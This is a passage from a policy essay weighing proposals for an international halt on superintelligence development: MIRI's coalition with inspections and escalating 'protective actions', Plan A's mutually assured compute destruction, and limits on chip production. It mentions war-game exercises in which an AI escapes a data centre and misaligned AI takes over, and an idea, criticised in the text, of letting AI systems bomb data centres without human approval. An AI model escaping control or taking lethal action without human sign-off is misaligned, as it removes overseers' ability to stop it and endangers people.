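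MAIM is therefore most convincing against a project that takes years and depends on a few enormous sites, and much less convincing in the last few weeks before superintelligence, when the temptation to finish is strongest.

### A coalition that can escalate

MIRI's proposed agreement replaces the vague trigger with numerical limits on training and chips, and gives members a procedure for responding to violations. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council. A technical body would support the council by tracking chips and inspecting facilities.

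The procedure is fast by diplomatic standards. According to MIRI, members could demand a challenge inspection within 24 hours, and its *Summary* gives an accused member five days to answer an inquiry. If the Council confirmed a violation, it could order extra monitoring, require the member to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. Protective actions start with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, and escalate through cyberattacks to seizing or destroying AI infrastructure.

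Members could use force only in an emergency or after the alternatives had failed. They would have to limit harm to bystanders, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work stopped. The Council would review whether each attack was necessary and proportionate.

An inspection and an answer could therefore take about six days. That is quick enough for a hidden two-year run but might be too slow for an open sprint. The Council acts by unanimous consent, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft does let members act on credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. In the most important case, where one of the two superpowers makes the attempt, the other would have to decide whether to act.

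A halt would also make the breakout time harder to estimate, because nobody would be doing the research that shows how quickly a secret project might advance. MIRI discusses, without taking a firm position, letting international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a cheater has. The project might show how much time was left, but it might also produce the kind of AI the agreement is meant to prevent.

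### States that do not join

A pause by the leaders alone would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about other developers, the next one would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

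MIRI proposes rewarding countries that join the coalition and penalizing those that stay out. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of AI services from outsiders. Most countries that already own many chips depend heavily on trade with the United States or China, which gives the coalition considerable influence over them.

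Members would also make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would pay for jobs in safer research, partly so that outsiders would have to offer more to recruit anyone.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond to a state that seeks dangerous technology, but neither example is very reassuring. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Iran stayed in the treaty and suffered repeated sabotage, yet its estimated breakout time still fell to about a week.

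The stronger part of MIRI's case is that outsiders could not make advanced chips if China, the United States and their close allies all cooperated, so a state with few chips would fail or take many years, even if it did not fear punishment. The argument is weaker for a state that already has many chips when the agreement begins. MIRI accepts that such a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could succeed before anyone stopped it. Members who doubted they could stop it might then abandon the agreement and join the race.

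A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and spend that time helping the coalition neutralise the member's large clusters. It would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. These terms suit a government that no longer thinks the agreement is worthwhile, but one that wants to build superintelligence has good reason to ignore them.

### War, political will and criminal groups

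MIRI acknowledges how coercive its plan could become. It imagines world leaders telling other countries to accept monitoring or have their AI infrastructure destroyed, even if those countries would regard that as grounds for military retaliation. MIRI calls the resulting inspections "verification at gunpoint". It thinks the threat would be credible because leaders who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would see an attack as self-defence.

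The United States and China acting together could coerce almost any other country. But if one of them cheated, the other would be threatening a nuclear power. The leaders making the threat would have to be nearly certain both that the project was dangerous and that an attack would stop it. A leader who put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent might reasonably fear war more than the project.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also list drawbacks that would make it hard to win support, including the loss of the American lead and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. It suggests that the two governments start with smaller steps, such as jointly promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and then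 set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs.

A crisis may come too late to help. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 role-playing exercises in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that leaders often let development get out of hand and reversed course only after something like an AI escaping from a data centre, which was usually too late. The players' behaviour reflects their own expectations, so this is weak evidence about real governments. The project puts the chance that something like Plan A, its own proposal, will happen at 5 to 20 per cent.

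Trade sanctions and diplomatic pressure have little effect on criminal groups. One reader of MIRI's essay asked what would stop a wealthy Latin American drug cartel from buying chips that a ban had made useless and hiring researchers whose work had become illegal. MIRI replied that the chips would keep their value, because owners could still use them to run existing models under supervision. It also expects governments to crack down on smuggling and social pressure to discourage researchers from joining such a group.

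The reply is fairly convincing for now. A cartel would struggle to assemble the necessary staff, and states can raid a criminal data centre with less risk of a wider war than if it belonged to another state. But the coalition would have to rely almost entirely on denial, so its protection would weaken as better algorithms reduced the number of chips and people a dangerous project needed.

### Open breakout and the chips left standing

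A government could break an agreement openly, though much of the debate about cheating concerns secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* judges that the breakdown of a deal is a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project. The AI Futures Project estimates about a 50 per cent chance that its deal collapses or badly degrades by 2040, compared with 10 per cent for a successful hidden project.

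Plan A makes a collapse more dangerous because it slows software progress while letting companies keep building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

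A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some experiments take a fixed time no matter how many chips a developer has. The last column of the table illustrates this with a case where ten weeks of a year's work cannot be sped up.

| Deal collapses in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Time for what would have been a year's sprint | The same, if ten weeks cannot be sped up |
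|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25-fold | About 15 days | About 12 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | About 600-fold | About 15 hours | Just over 10 weeks |

The difference matters for the timing condition because governments could conceivably organise a response in ten weeks, but not in 15 hours. Kokotajlo's own guess for 2033 is about a month. Nobody has measured how much of the work needs a fixed time, and the ten weeks are only an example.

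Under Plan A, published methods would accumulate along with chips. Companies would publish even the methods that regulators later ban, so a government that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. Several countries would have enough chips to try this, and each would be tempted to go first if it suspected another of preparing to.

### Would either government destroy the data centres?

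The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. American companies would build their new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese companies would build theirs in a country such as Canada. The chips would need regular coded messages from the rival government to keep working. If the deal collapsed, each side could switch off or seize the other's new data centres, and both would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

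Kokotajlo argues that this would be much less likely to cause a war than missile strikes on a rival's home territory. Staff would probably destroy their own chips rather than let the other side capture them.

Davidson doubts that enforcement would work quickly enough. A cheater could tamper with the monitoring equipment, disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. It could also copy its weights and research elsewhere before losing the chips. Kokotajlo's main proposal for detecting cheating quickly is to publish the activity of research data centres in real time, so that rival companies and governments can look for violations.

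Davidson's deeper worry is that a government would choose not to act. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking first in a nuclear standoff could also stop it from punishing a country that broke the deal. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return, and by the 2030s these would support much of its economy. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could soon rebuild.

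Retaliation might even worsen China's position in the race. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Each country also keeps its share of the pre-deal chips in storage, where the mechanism does not threaten them. By Forethought's figures, if both sides lost all their other computing power, the American advantage would grow from less than twofold to tenfold.

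Kokotajlo accepts that the harm would be enormous and says this is deliberate, because governments should destroy each other's data centres only to prevent something worse, not over a tariff dispute. He thinks the danger would probably be lower than on the present path if the United States announced that it had found a safe route to superintelligence and other countries were not frightened enough to act.

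This defence works only if governments judge the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo names regulators' mistakes as the plan's biggest risk. Regulators might hesitate because the evidence is ambiguous or because the economic loss is certain and immediate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo recalls about two exercises in which a deal limited computing power for years with little progress on safety. In those exercises, a new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The deals lacked Plan A's research transparency, but they show how a change of government could end an agreement.

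Davidson suggests a possible fix, which is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible and remove the delay. But a false alarm would then destroy much of the world economy, and the plan would give AI systems control of weapons before people could be sure of controlling AI.

The host countries could also complicate the plan. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats them as convenient locations, although they are sovereign states that would bargain for their own interests. Kokotajlo replies that some country would volunteer for the money and influence. That seems likely, but part of that influence would come from being able to seize or destroy the data centres, so the deal's survival would depend on one more government.

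### Building fewer chips instead

Davidson proposes instead to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, anyone who wanted to race would first have to build the extra chips, which would give other governments time to act. Davidson also argues that it is easier to start with a ban and allow more chips later than to build them and then persuade their owners to destroy them.

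Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers Plan A for several reasons. Nobody can reverse the discovery of an algorithm the way a government can destroy a data centre. New kinds of AI may also make existing safety methods ineffective, whereas running more copies of a familiar kind adds less risk. Some safe designs may need ten times as much computing power, for example because the AI reasons in language that people can read. A world with plenty of chips could run them.

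A reader of the scenario suggested a more drastic step, which was to destroy many existing chips along with the factories, the lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines. The specialist teams would disperse so that their knowledge was lost. After a collapse, a government would have to rebuild the industry before it could race at full speed.

The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden projects more dangerous. The owner of 100,000 secret chips would have little advantage if there were many legal data centres, but without them could have the most advanced AI project anywhere. By 2040, after years of improving its algorithms, that project might be only a few years from automating AI research.

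Limits on chip production therefore reduce the danger from an open breakout but increase the danger from a hidden one. The team's estimates seem to favour limits, because they rate a collapse as much more likely than a hidden success, but they assume that legal companies keep building. If those companies stopped, a hidden success would probably become more likely, by an amount that depends on how many chips inspectors fail to find.
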